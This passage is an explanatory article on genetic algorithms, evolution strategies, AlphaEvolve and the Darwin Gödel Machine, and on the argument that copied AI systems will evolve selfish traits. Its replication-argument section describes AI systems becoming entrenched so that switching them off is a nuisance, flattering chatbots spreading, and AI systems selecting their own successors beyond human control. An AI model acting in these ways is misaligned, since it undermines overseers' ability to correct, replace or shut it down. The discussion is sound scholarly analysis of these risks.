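# Genetic algorithms and open-ended evolution as routes to artificial intelligence, and whether AI made this way goes on evolving

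## What evolution requires, and what the replication argument claims

A genetic algorithm is a computer program that finds a good solution to a problem by repeatedly improving a population of candidate solutions. In each round it scores the candidates, discards the poor ones, and copies the good ones with small changes. Genetic algorithms are the classic kind of evolutionary search, which includes any method that improves candidates by repeated copying, variation and selection. A candidate can be as simple as a string of bits, or it can be an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. Some recent agents rewrite their own code.

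The idea is about as old as the digital computer. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) report in *Digital Genesis* that it seems to have arisen independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine by mutating its program and having a human experimenter judge the results. He tried this and taught his machine a few things, but said the experiment was not really a success. Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked in Princeton from 1953 to 1956, wanted to create an "unlimited" evolution of digital organisms inside a computer. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers used evolution only as a practical tool for optimisation.

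Two arguments connect evolution to the future of AI, and they are easy to confuse. The first is about whether evolution could produce an AI as intelligent as a human. The second is that once people copy AI systems in large numbers and change them along the way, the systems might begin to evolve in their own right, toward whatever helps them spread. Assessing either argument depends on knowing what evolution requires, which is surprisingly little.

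### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard statement of what evolution requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he reduced Darwin's account of a struggle for existence among organisms to three conditions, and any population that meets them will evolve by natural selection.

The members of the population must vary in their traits. In a flask of bacteria, some strains divide sooner than others. Language models differ in size, speed and cost to run.

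Offspring must also inherit those traits, meaning they resemble their parents more than they resemble the population as a whole. Long-legged wolves tend to have long-legged pups. Software can inherit traits more reliably than wolves do. bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs* that a copy of a model is identical to the original, and that a modified model keeps most of its parent's traits unless fine-tuning (a further round of training, usually on narrower material) overwrites them.

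Finally, the traits must affect how much their carriers reproduce. If long legs let a wolf catch prey that a shorter-legged wolf would miss, the long-legged wolf will tend to raise more pups. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none, and developers choose among them by size, speed and capability. If a fire destroys every copy of a model, the model leaves no descendants, but this doesn't meet the requirement because the model's traits didn't cause the loss.

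Lewontin's 1970 wording was slightly different, requiring a correlation between the fitness of parents and the fitness of their offspring. By 1985, in a version quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he required instead that offspring resemble their parents in their traits, and he called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient. The later wording is easier to apply to software, since one can check directly whether a copy has the traits of its original.

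One of Lewontin's examples shows that variation and inheritance lead to selection only when the variants also reproduce at different rates. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. In 41 minutes, the ordinary RNA would double ten times and the mutant more than twenty, so from an equal start the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than 1,400 to one. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so their proportions would have stayed the same, even though the two kinds still differed and passed on their differences.

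The same reasoning has a mathematical form, the Price equation. Let *z* be an individual's trait, *w* the number of offspring it leaves, and Δ*z* the average difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. A bar marks a population average, Cov is the covariance and E the average over all parents. Then the change in the average trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

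The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The Δ*z* term corrects for imperfect inheritance. Suppose fifty of a hundred chatbots give flattering answers (*z* = 1) and fifty do not (*z* = 0). Developers make three copies of each flattering chatbot and one of each of the others, then retire the originals. With perfect copying, the covariance term is 0.5/2, or 0.25, and the flattering share rises from a half to three quarters. Now suppose copying randomizes the trait, so that every copy has an even chance of being flattering. The Δ*z* term is then −0.25 on average, the two terms cancel, and the share stays at a half no matter how many copies developers make of the flattering chatbots.

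The main source of the worry about copied AI systems is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks stresses that the Price equation does not refer to genes or biology. Lewontin had made much the same point without mathematics. His conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. They also don't require scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

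In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) argues that the conditions above are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new things without settling on a final one.

### Replicators, lineages and two senses of fitness

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced "replicator" as a general word for the things that evolution copies. *Darwin's LLMs* quotes his definition of a replicator as "any entity in the universe of which copies are made". Genes are the original example, but computer files also fit the definition, including trained AI models, which are large files of numbers.

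A replicator does not have to do its own copying. Spiegelman's RNA depended on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied, and a file depends on a computer and usually on someone who wants a second copy. The fact that AI systems need people and hardware to multiply is therefore not an objection to the idea of AI evolution.

Accounts of evolution differ on how exact the copying must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins held that natural selection requires replicators, while other accounts require only reproduction. Hendrycks requires even less, counting it as inheritance when a company trains a new model from scratch but reuses the design, data and training environments of an older one. It is hard to think of an AI system that inherits nothing under that definition.

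Many replicators have little or no variation. A million identical copies of one chatbot, for example, give selection nothing to act on. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses also spread without mutating. Living things get variation partly from copying errors. Digital copying makes very few errors, so the differences among AI systems will mostly come from changes made by engineers, training runs or other AIs.

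A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants joined by copying. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives the succession from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as an example, though this again uses "copying" loosely, since each was a new model built on the experience of the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull held that what evolves is usually a lineage. A single wolf never evolves longer legs. Likewise, a single AI system that learns on the job is not thereby evolving in Lewontin's sense, which requires descendants.

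"Fitness" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them causes trouble. In evolutionary search, it usually means the fitness score, the number an evaluator gives a candidate. In biology, it concerns descendants, and "reproductive fitness" here means the number of descendants a system leaves, whatever the cause. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) defines fitness as reproductive success, and Hendrycks likewise means the degree to which an AI system propagates.

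In a genetic algorithm the two go together, because a candidate's score determines how many offspring it gets. The outer loop, the program that copies, varies, scores and discards candidates, enforces this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system of coding agents that modify themselves, works the same way. As Boudry describes it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on two sets of programming problems. Performance on those problems largely determines which agents become parents.

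Outside such a loop, a model's performance and its number of descendants can be completely unrelated. A mediocre model that anyone can download for free may leave thousands of descendants, while a model that tops every benchmark may leave none because its maker neither releases it nor builds on it.

### Who copies, and who chooses

Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the copying, or determines which variants leave more copies. Boudry and Friederich observe that the conditions hold just as well when an intelligent breeder makes every selection as when the weather determines which variants survive. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with selection by breeders before turning to selection in nature.

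Several recent writers therefore split selection in two. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control which systems have offspring. Dogs are the familiar case, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a digital one, since people chose its tests. In ecosystem selection, the pressure comes from the surroundings, and no one sets the criteria or controls the copying. Bacteria in a hospital that uses antibiotics are under ecosystem selection, and they become resistant even though the doctors don't want them to. The usual digital example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

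Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction with the words "domesticated" and "feral". Their test is whether humans control reproduction, which is a matter of degree. House cats only partly pass, because most roam and choose their own mates. An animal or a machine can pass the test and still be dangerous. If an army bred AI systems for lethality and kept full control of their copying, those systems would count as domesticated.

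Some cases fit neither category well. If an AI system designs its own successors and picks the ones to keep, the selector has foresight but is not a person. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect such selection to be any blinder than selection by humans. But humans would not control it, and their control is what makes breeder selection reassuring. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two categories useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

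### The replication argument

With these terms in place, the worry about copied AI systems can take the form of an argument.

1. People and programs copy AI systems with variation, and the copies resemble their originals.
2. Variants differ in how many copies they leave because of their traits.
3. So AI systems evolve by natural selection.
4. Natural selection favours traits that spread a lineage, even at others' expense.
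5. So AI systems will acquire such traits whatever their makers intended.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest version of the argument, and the AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* condenses it into a few lines for students. Both call the resulting traits "selfish", meaning that they increase their bearer's propagation, often in ways that harm others. Such traits don't require selfish intentions. The lancet liver fluke, for example, has none, but it takes over an ant and drives it up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both of them.

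Hendrycks's more mundane software example compares two kinds of AI system, one that operators can switch off easily and one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. Over the years, operators will drop the first kind more often. The second kind persists and leaves more descendants, though nobody set out to build an AI that resists being switched off.

Whether people copy AI systems with heritable variation, and whether traits affect the number of copies, are empirical questions. If the answer to both is yes, step 3 follows, because Lewontin's conditions are sufficient, but it follows only in a broad sense of "natural selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls this usage "capacious". It covers the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction, including in dog breeding.

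Step 4 is harder to pin down. On a weak reading, it means that traits which lead to more copies become more common, which is close to a truism. The worrying part is the phrase "even at others' expense". Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which brings the mothers back into season, and Hendrycks cites an estimate that this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. Breeders of companion dogs, meanwhile, have spent generations removing animals that bite. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so something else must explain why one lineage became ruthless and the other affectionate. The obvious candidate is who controlled the breeding.

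That also bears on step 5. The makers' intentions don't matter only if they don't determine which systems leave copies. Hendrycks thinks competition will leave makers little real choice, while Boudry and Friederich think buyers and developers will go on selecting for docility. The debate was still going on in the scientific press in July 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong.

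The feasibility argument is a different one. Blind evolution produced human intelligence. So people can produce it too, perhaps by running evolution on computers.

Szathmáry and Steels come close to it in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, where they credit evolution with the human mind and say that AI development will inevitably use the same power. That claim concerns how an AI might come to exist. The replication argument concerns what happens to AI systems afterwards, and it applies as much to models trained in the ordinary way as to evolved ones. One can accept either argument and reject the other. For example, engineers might evolve a brilliant system, stop the outer loop, and from then on make only exact copies of it.

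Still, the two arguments meet when an AI comes out of an evolutionary search. Its ancestors varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of offspring, but the finished system may not carry on as they did. The first question is whether building AI by evolution secures steps 1 to 3 for the finished system, so that it and its copies go on evolving. The second is whether, if they do, step 4 follows in the strong sense that should worry people.

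## How a genetic algorithm copies, varies and selects

Whether an evolved AI goes on evolving depends partly on what did the copying during its development. In a genetic algorithm, the outer loop does all the copying, and the candidates never copy themselves.

John Holland set out the method in a 1975 book. Colin Reeves calls that year pivotal for the field, but notes that evolutionary computing took off only in the 1980s, partly because it needed so much computing power. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes two uses for these programs, solving problems and modelling evolution. People who want to build AI mostly care about solving problems.

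### The algorithm step by step

The programmer first chooses an encoding, a way to write any possible solution as a string. One of Mitchell's examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who remembers only the last round can face four situations: both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the player defected, or both defected. Four bits therefore describe a complete strategy, with 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect" in each situation. With the situations in that order, 1010 is the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

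The outer loop fills the first population with random strings and gives each a fitness score, such as the points a strategy wins over many games. Most random strings score badly, but some score better than others, and those differences are enough for selection to begin.

Next the loop draws parents, favouring strings with high scores. In crossover, it cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their tails, so each child begins like one parent and ends like the other. In mutation, it occasionally flips a bit. The children then replace the old population and the loop repeats. It stops when a string scores well enough or after a set number of generations. The programmer keeps the best string and usually deletes the rest.

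In pseudocode, with *n* strings (an even number), crossover probability *c* and mutation probability *m*:

```
population = n random strings
score every string
repeat until a score is high enough or time runs out:
    offspring = empty list
    while offspring holds fewer than n strings:
        draw two parents, favouring high scores
        copy them
        with probability c, cut both copies at one random point
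            and swap their tails
        flip each bit of each copy with probability m
        add both copies to offspring
    population = offspring
    score every string
return the best string found
```

The online tutorial *IV. Genetic Algorithm* outlines the same procedure and notes that without crossover, offspring are exact copies of their parents. If *c* and *m* were both zero, good strings would spread through the population but no new strings would appear.

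There are several ways to favour high scores. The classic one is score-proportional selection, in which string *i*, with score *f*ᵢ, has this chance of being the parent at each draw:

*p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

Goldberg, in *A Simple Genetic Algorithm*, compares selection to spinning a biased roulette wheel. Each string gets a slice proportional to its score, and the algorithm spins the wheel once for each parent it needs.

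### One generation by hand

Suppose the task is to find the five-bit string with the most ones. A person can see the answer immediately, but the outer loop can use only the scores. Here is a first population of four strings.

| String | Score | Chance per draw | Expected copies in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10110 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 01111 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 00100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

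The mean score is 2.5. After selection, the expected mean is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.0. So selection alone raises the expected mean by 0.5, though it creates no new strings.

These are averages, and any one generation can differ from them. The best string, 01111, has a 0.6 chance of not being picked in each draw, so about 13% of the time (0.6⁴) it is not picked in any of the four. Losing it would matter because it is the only string with a one in the last place. Many programmers prevent this by always copying the best string unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

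Now suppose the loop draws 01111 and 10110 as parents and cuts them after the second bit. The children are 01110 and 10111, with scores of 3 and 4. On this task crossover never changes the total number of ones, which is seven here, but only redistributes them between the two strings. A cut after the first bit would have produced 00110 and 11111, and 11111 is the perfect answer. Crossover is useful because it can combine good pieces that arose in different strings.

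If the loop flips each bit with probability 0.1, a typical selected string, with three ones and two zeros, loses 0.3 ones on average and gains 0.2. Mutation therefore lowers the expected mean by 0.1, to 2.9. In the Price equation, selection contributes the covariance term of +0.5 and mutation the inheritance term of −0.1.

The loop still needs mutation. If 01111 died out, no remaining string would have a one in the last place, so crossover could not put one there and only a chance mutation could. But too much mutation is worse than none. At a rate of 0.5, every child would be a random string regardless of its parents, and selection would have no effect.

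A weakness of score-proportional selection is that adding 100 to every score would nearly stop it. The strings would stay in the same order, but each would have almost exactly a one-in-four chance at every draw. A common alternative is the tournament, in which the loop picks a few strings at random and makes the best of them a parent, so only the order of the scores matters. In this population, a tournament between two different strings yields a parent with an expected score of 3.33, so it also favors high scores more strongly than the roulette wheel does.

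Five bits allow only 32 possible strings, so trying them all would be easier than running a genetic algorithm. A method that builds on partial successes becomes useful when there are too many strings to try, as with a hundred bits, which allow about 10³⁰.

### Evolving programs and neural networks

The same loop works on candidates other than bit strings. In genetic programming, which John Koza did much to popularise in the early 1990s, each candidate is a computer program. If the loop cut two programs at a random character and swapped the ends, the children would rarely run. Koza therefore wrote programs as trees. In the tree for (*x* × *x*) + 1, the plus sign is at the top, with *x* × *x* on one branch and 1 on the other. Crossover swaps whole branches, so the children still run.

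Suppose the goal is to find a formula that gives 3, 12 and 27 when *x* is 1, 2 and 3. One parent is (*x* × *x*) + 1, which misses by a total of 25 over the three inputs. The other is (*x* + 2) × 3, which misses by 18. If the loop swaps the first parent's *x* × *x* with the second parent's *x* + 2, one child is (*x* + 2) + 1, which misses by 29 and is worse than both parents. The other child is (*x* × *x*) × 3, which gives all three numbers correctly.

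A random change to a long program usually breaks it, so some recent systems have a language model make the edits.

Neural networks can also be candidates, and researchers call this neuroevolution. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which calculates the direction to nudge each weight to reduce the network's error. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) describes neuroevolution as having no such learning rule. The outer loop tests whole networks on a task, gives each a fitness score, and breeds from the ones it selects. This discards a lot of information, since testing a network with a million weights yields a single number. But it works where there is no gradient to calculate. For example, a network can't gain a fraction of a neuron, so gradient descent has no direct way to decide whether to add one.

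NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, is the best-known method for evolving a network's structure along with its weights. According to *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018), it starts with minimal networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. One variation operator then adds a connection between two existing neurons. Another replaces a connection with a new neuron and two connections, one leading into the neuron and one leading out.

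Evolving a network's structure creates difficulties that bit strings don't have, and *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) explains how NEAT deals with them. Two networks of different shapes have no obvious place to cut for crossover, so NEAT gives each new gene a historical marking that allows genes with the same origin to be lined up, even in networks that have since diverged. A new neuron also tends to need a few generations of weight changes before it becomes useful, and selection might eliminate it before then. NEAT puts structural innovations into separate species so that they don't disappear too early. To keep solutions small, it starts with minimal networks and adds neurons and connections gradually.

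Evolution can also design a network's layout while gradient descent trains its weights. *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a textbook on the field, includes AmoebaNet, an image classifier from Google, among the successes of this approach. Gradient descent trained each candidate network from scratch, and the evolutionary search bred new candidates from the layouts that worked best after training. The new candidates inherited their parents' layouts but not their trained weights.

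For a long time, evolving the weights themselves worked only for fairly small networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a genetic algorithm that succeeded with about four million weights using mutation alone. Another tuned about 9.5 million weights in a language model, but did worse than gradient descent. Large language models have billions of weights, and most researchers assumed that evolution couldn't search a space that size.

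### Evolution strategies

The evolution strategy overturned this assumption. It began in the 1960s as a very simple search with one parent and one offspring, and the loop kept the better of the two. In the modern version, the loop makes many noisy copies of a single parent, scores them all, and moves the parent toward the ones that did well.

Let θ be the parent's weights, written as one long list. To make offspring *i*, the loop draws a list of random numbers εᵢ of the same length, multiplies it by a small noise scale σ, and adds it to θ. The offspring gets a score *R*ᵢ. With *N* offspring and a step size α, the update is

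θ_new = θ + (α / *N*) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + *Z*₂ε₂ + … + *Z*ₙεₙ), where *n* = *N* and *Z*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

The parent moves toward offspring that score above the average, which have a positive *Z*, and away from those that score below it.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight of 0, the ideal value is 0.2, and the score is minus the squared distance from the ideal, so the parent scores −0.04. With σ = 1 and random numbers of +1 and −1, the two offspring have weights of 1 and −1. They score −0.64 and −1.44, which gives *Z* values of +1 and −1. If α is 0.1, the update is (0.1 / 2) × (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = 0.1. The new parent has a weight of 0.1 and scores −0.01, which is better than the old parent, even though both offspring scored much worse than the old parent.

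*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that the method's objective is the average score of the offspring. It therefore favours parents whose close variants also score well.

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, applied this to all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion weights, using only 30 offspring per update. They say that earlier work had needed 10,000 or more for far smaller networks, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum in the best-known earlier study as 1,440.

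Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with several versions of reinforcement learning, the usual way to fine-tune a model on tasks with checkable answers. Evolution strategies scored higher on all seven models. The margin was under a percentage point on the smallest, but evolution strategies raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 43.8%. If anything, the comparison favored reinforcement learning, because the team searched for good settings for every reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for all the evolutionary ones.

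Evolution and reinforcement learning performed about equally well on school and competition mathematics. On one standard set of 500 problems, the base model scored 53.0%, three evolved versions scored 76.6% to 80.6%, and three models trained by reinforcement learning scored 78.0% to 80.6%. Evolution also raised one model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and another's on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. Neither of these two tests included a reinforcement learning run for comparison.

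Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley then used the same code in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* to compare evolution strategies with GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. On Countdown with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, GRPO scored 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%. Qiu's team had got a similar 16.8% from evolution strategies on that model, but at most 14.9% from GRPO. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well each team got GRPO to work.

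More worryingly, the Berkeley team found that the evolved model lost older skills. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. The model trained with GRPO held steady. After 500 updates, the evolved model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's had. Abdi and colleagues think this drift causes the forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes that, reporting that large movements in the weights need not change much of what a model does or make it forget. The forgetting result comes from one model, one new task and one old task.

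By late 2026, researchers had proposed a number of improvements. Sarkar and colleagues reduced the number of random numbers needed to give every offspring its own noise. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights normally takes almost 17 million per offspring. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise by multiplying two thin strips of numbers, so the same layer can need as few as 8,192. For models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times faster at large population sizes. Using 32 processors for 12 hours, they raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems.

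They also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text slightly better than a comparable one trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, but training it took around 180 times as much processor time. EGGROLL is therefore an inefficient way to train a model that gradient descent can train. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) has since halved the number of tests needed for each direction of noise.

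*DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed how heavily the score weights problems of different difficulty, and had the model revisit some of them. Averaged over five models, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 72.07% to 73.53%, slightly above GRPO's 73.26%. Such a small gap is weak evidence about which method is better, but it suggests that evolution strategies now perform comparably to GRPO.

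The method also has the advantage of needing only a score, which can measure anything. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) aims to make a model's answer to a question agree with its separate report about its own knowledge. Rewarding a match between two outputs is hard with ordinary training on one example at a time, but an evolution strategy can score the match directly.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, from Qiu's laboratory, followed up in November 2026 with *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They found that what happened in the one-weight example also happens in real language models. Early in training, a fair share of the offspring beat the parent. Later, there are long stretches when none do, yet the parent keeps improving. They saw this in two families of language model and in a small image classifier with 60,000 weights.

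Their explanation depends on the size of the noise. A trained model is already well adjusted, so a big random change to all its weights nearly always hurts. The changes that hurt less tend to point in useful directions. Smaller changes produce some better offspring, but the scores differ so little that chance fluctuations hide the differences, and training slows down. When the team followed only the best of the 30 offspring, scaled down to a normal step, the model improved, but by less than when all 30 counted. Averaging across offspring reinforces the useful part of the noise and largely cancels the rest, which shrinks by a factor of the square root of *N*.

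It doesn't cancel completely. For a model with 7 billion weights, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each step goes about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. That accounts for the huge drift the Berkeley team measured. It also somewhat supports the view that most of the drift is harmless, since the model keeps getting better at its task.

An evolution strategy is an odd sort of evolution because it has barely any lineages for selection to choose among. In a genetic algorithm, lineages branch and compete. The string 01111 may leave three offspring and 00100 none, and a string ten generations later can have ancestors all over the original population. In an evolution strategy, no offspring becomes a parent, and there is only a single line of parents, each a slightly adjusted version of the one before. Qiu's version doesn't even keep the offspring side by side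 as separate files. The program adds noise to the parent's weights, runs the test, and subtracts the same noise, keeping only the score and the number it needs to regenerate the noise.

### What the outer loop does

In all these methods, the algorithm copies the candidates, which do not reproduce on their own. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as the main difference between evolutionary algorithms and programs that copy themselves, such as those in Tierra. The algorithm also controls when candidates die. It usually keeps the population at a fixed size and replaces every candidate on a schedule, whereas living populations grow, shrink and sometimes die out.

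Candidates don't gain the ability to copy themselves as they improve. The string 11111 can't copy itself any more than 00000 can, and a network evolved to play a game very well can only play that game. If the programmer stops the loop, the population sits on the disk and does nothing. While the loop runs, the selection is breeder selection, because people wrote the loop and chose the score.

| Variant | Who copies | Who varies | Who selects |
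|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | The outer loop copies the parents it draws | The outer loop swaps tails and flips bits | The outer loop draws parents by score |
| Genetic programming | The outer loop copies program trees | The outer loop swaps branches | The outer loop runs each program on test cases and favours the best |
| Neuroevolution (NEAT) | The outer loop copies descriptions of networks | The outer loop changes weights and adds neurons and connections | The outer loop compares scores, with new structures protected in separate species |
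| Evolution strategy | The outer loop makes *N* copies of one parent | The outer loop adds random noise to the weights | The outer loop weights the noise by score, updates the parent and discards every offspring |

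## Evolving programs and AI agents with language models

In the methods described so far, the outer loop changes candidates at random, which rarely works on long programs. A language model can instead read the parent program and the tests it failed, then write a change that has a reasonable chance of helping. Evolution through Large Models, an early method of this kind, used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators" (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026).

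Variation of this kind is directed, meaning that it aims at a particular problem, whereas mutations in nature are undirected. When a hospital starts using a new antibiotic, for example, bacteria don't become more likely to produce the mutation that would save them. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from, so a population with directed variation can still evolve. In the five-bit example above, random mutation lowered the expected number of ones by 0.1, but a language model that understood the task would turn zeros into ones, making the Δ*z* term of the Price equation positive. In principle, the population could then improve even if every string had the same number of offspring.

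Inheritance changes too, because a coding agent that works out a better way to edit files can write the method into its own program, and every copy of that program will include it. By contrast, a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms that come from years of hammering, and AmoebaNet's networks had to learn everything again in each generation.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used this approach to discover new mathematical objects. It kept a collection of Python functions, and a language model read some of them and wrote new ones. It could evolve only a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines, needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from a small language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, who introduced its successor in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), report that larger models brought no benefit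 to FunSearch.

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language. It does benefit from stronger models, and thousands of samples are enough. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives each program one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. The outer loop then repeats these steps:

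1. It draws a parent from a database of past programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model writes a change, usually by quoting the lines to replace and giving the new ones.
4. The loop applies the change and runs the child program through the evaluation function.
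5. It stores promising children in the database with their scores.

In one of Novikov's examples, the language model generated a bigger network and a different training method for a program that trains an image classifier. Unlike a flipped bit in a genetic algorithm, these changes came with an explanation that they would help the classifier learn more complex features and perform better on new images.

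The team used two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. Each program goes through easy tests before hard ones, so bad programs fail early, but testing a single candidate can still take around 100 hours of computing.

The team borrowed from two older methods to keep the database from filling up with near-copies of one good program. Island models keep several populations that evolve mostly apart. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that MAP-Elites groups programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group. A short program can then survive as the best of the short ones, even if longer programs beat it.

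AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the method that students learn takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 shortcut takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. One can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones, so the saving repeats at every level. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five levels, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

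AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The evaluation function scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it reached and how reliably it reached that number. The program improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes, including the one the 48-step method applies to.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. They also applied it to four engineering problems at Google, where its results included a better way to schedule jobs in the company's data centres.

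In theoretical computer science, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen results about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's progress report from May, describes uses ranging from physics to power grids. Google credits the system with more accurate disaster predictions and better error correction in DNA sequencing. Hong reported in DigitalToday that it cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%. In July 2026 Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

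People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and found that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after seeing its results, so they acted like breeders who keep revising the standard they select by.

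### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, a language model edits the programs, and the model doesn't change during a run. The programs can't write their own successors. One that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, for example, can't edit code. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which can also edit their own code because they are built to edit code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead.

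*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness, everything around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves only the harness. It began with one simple agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files.

**Choosing a parent.** The outer loop keeps an archive of agents and favours those that score well but have few working children, meaning children that can still edit code. Let *a*ᵢ be the fraction of problems that agent *i* solves and *n*ᵢ its number of working children. Its weight is

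*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a*ᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ)

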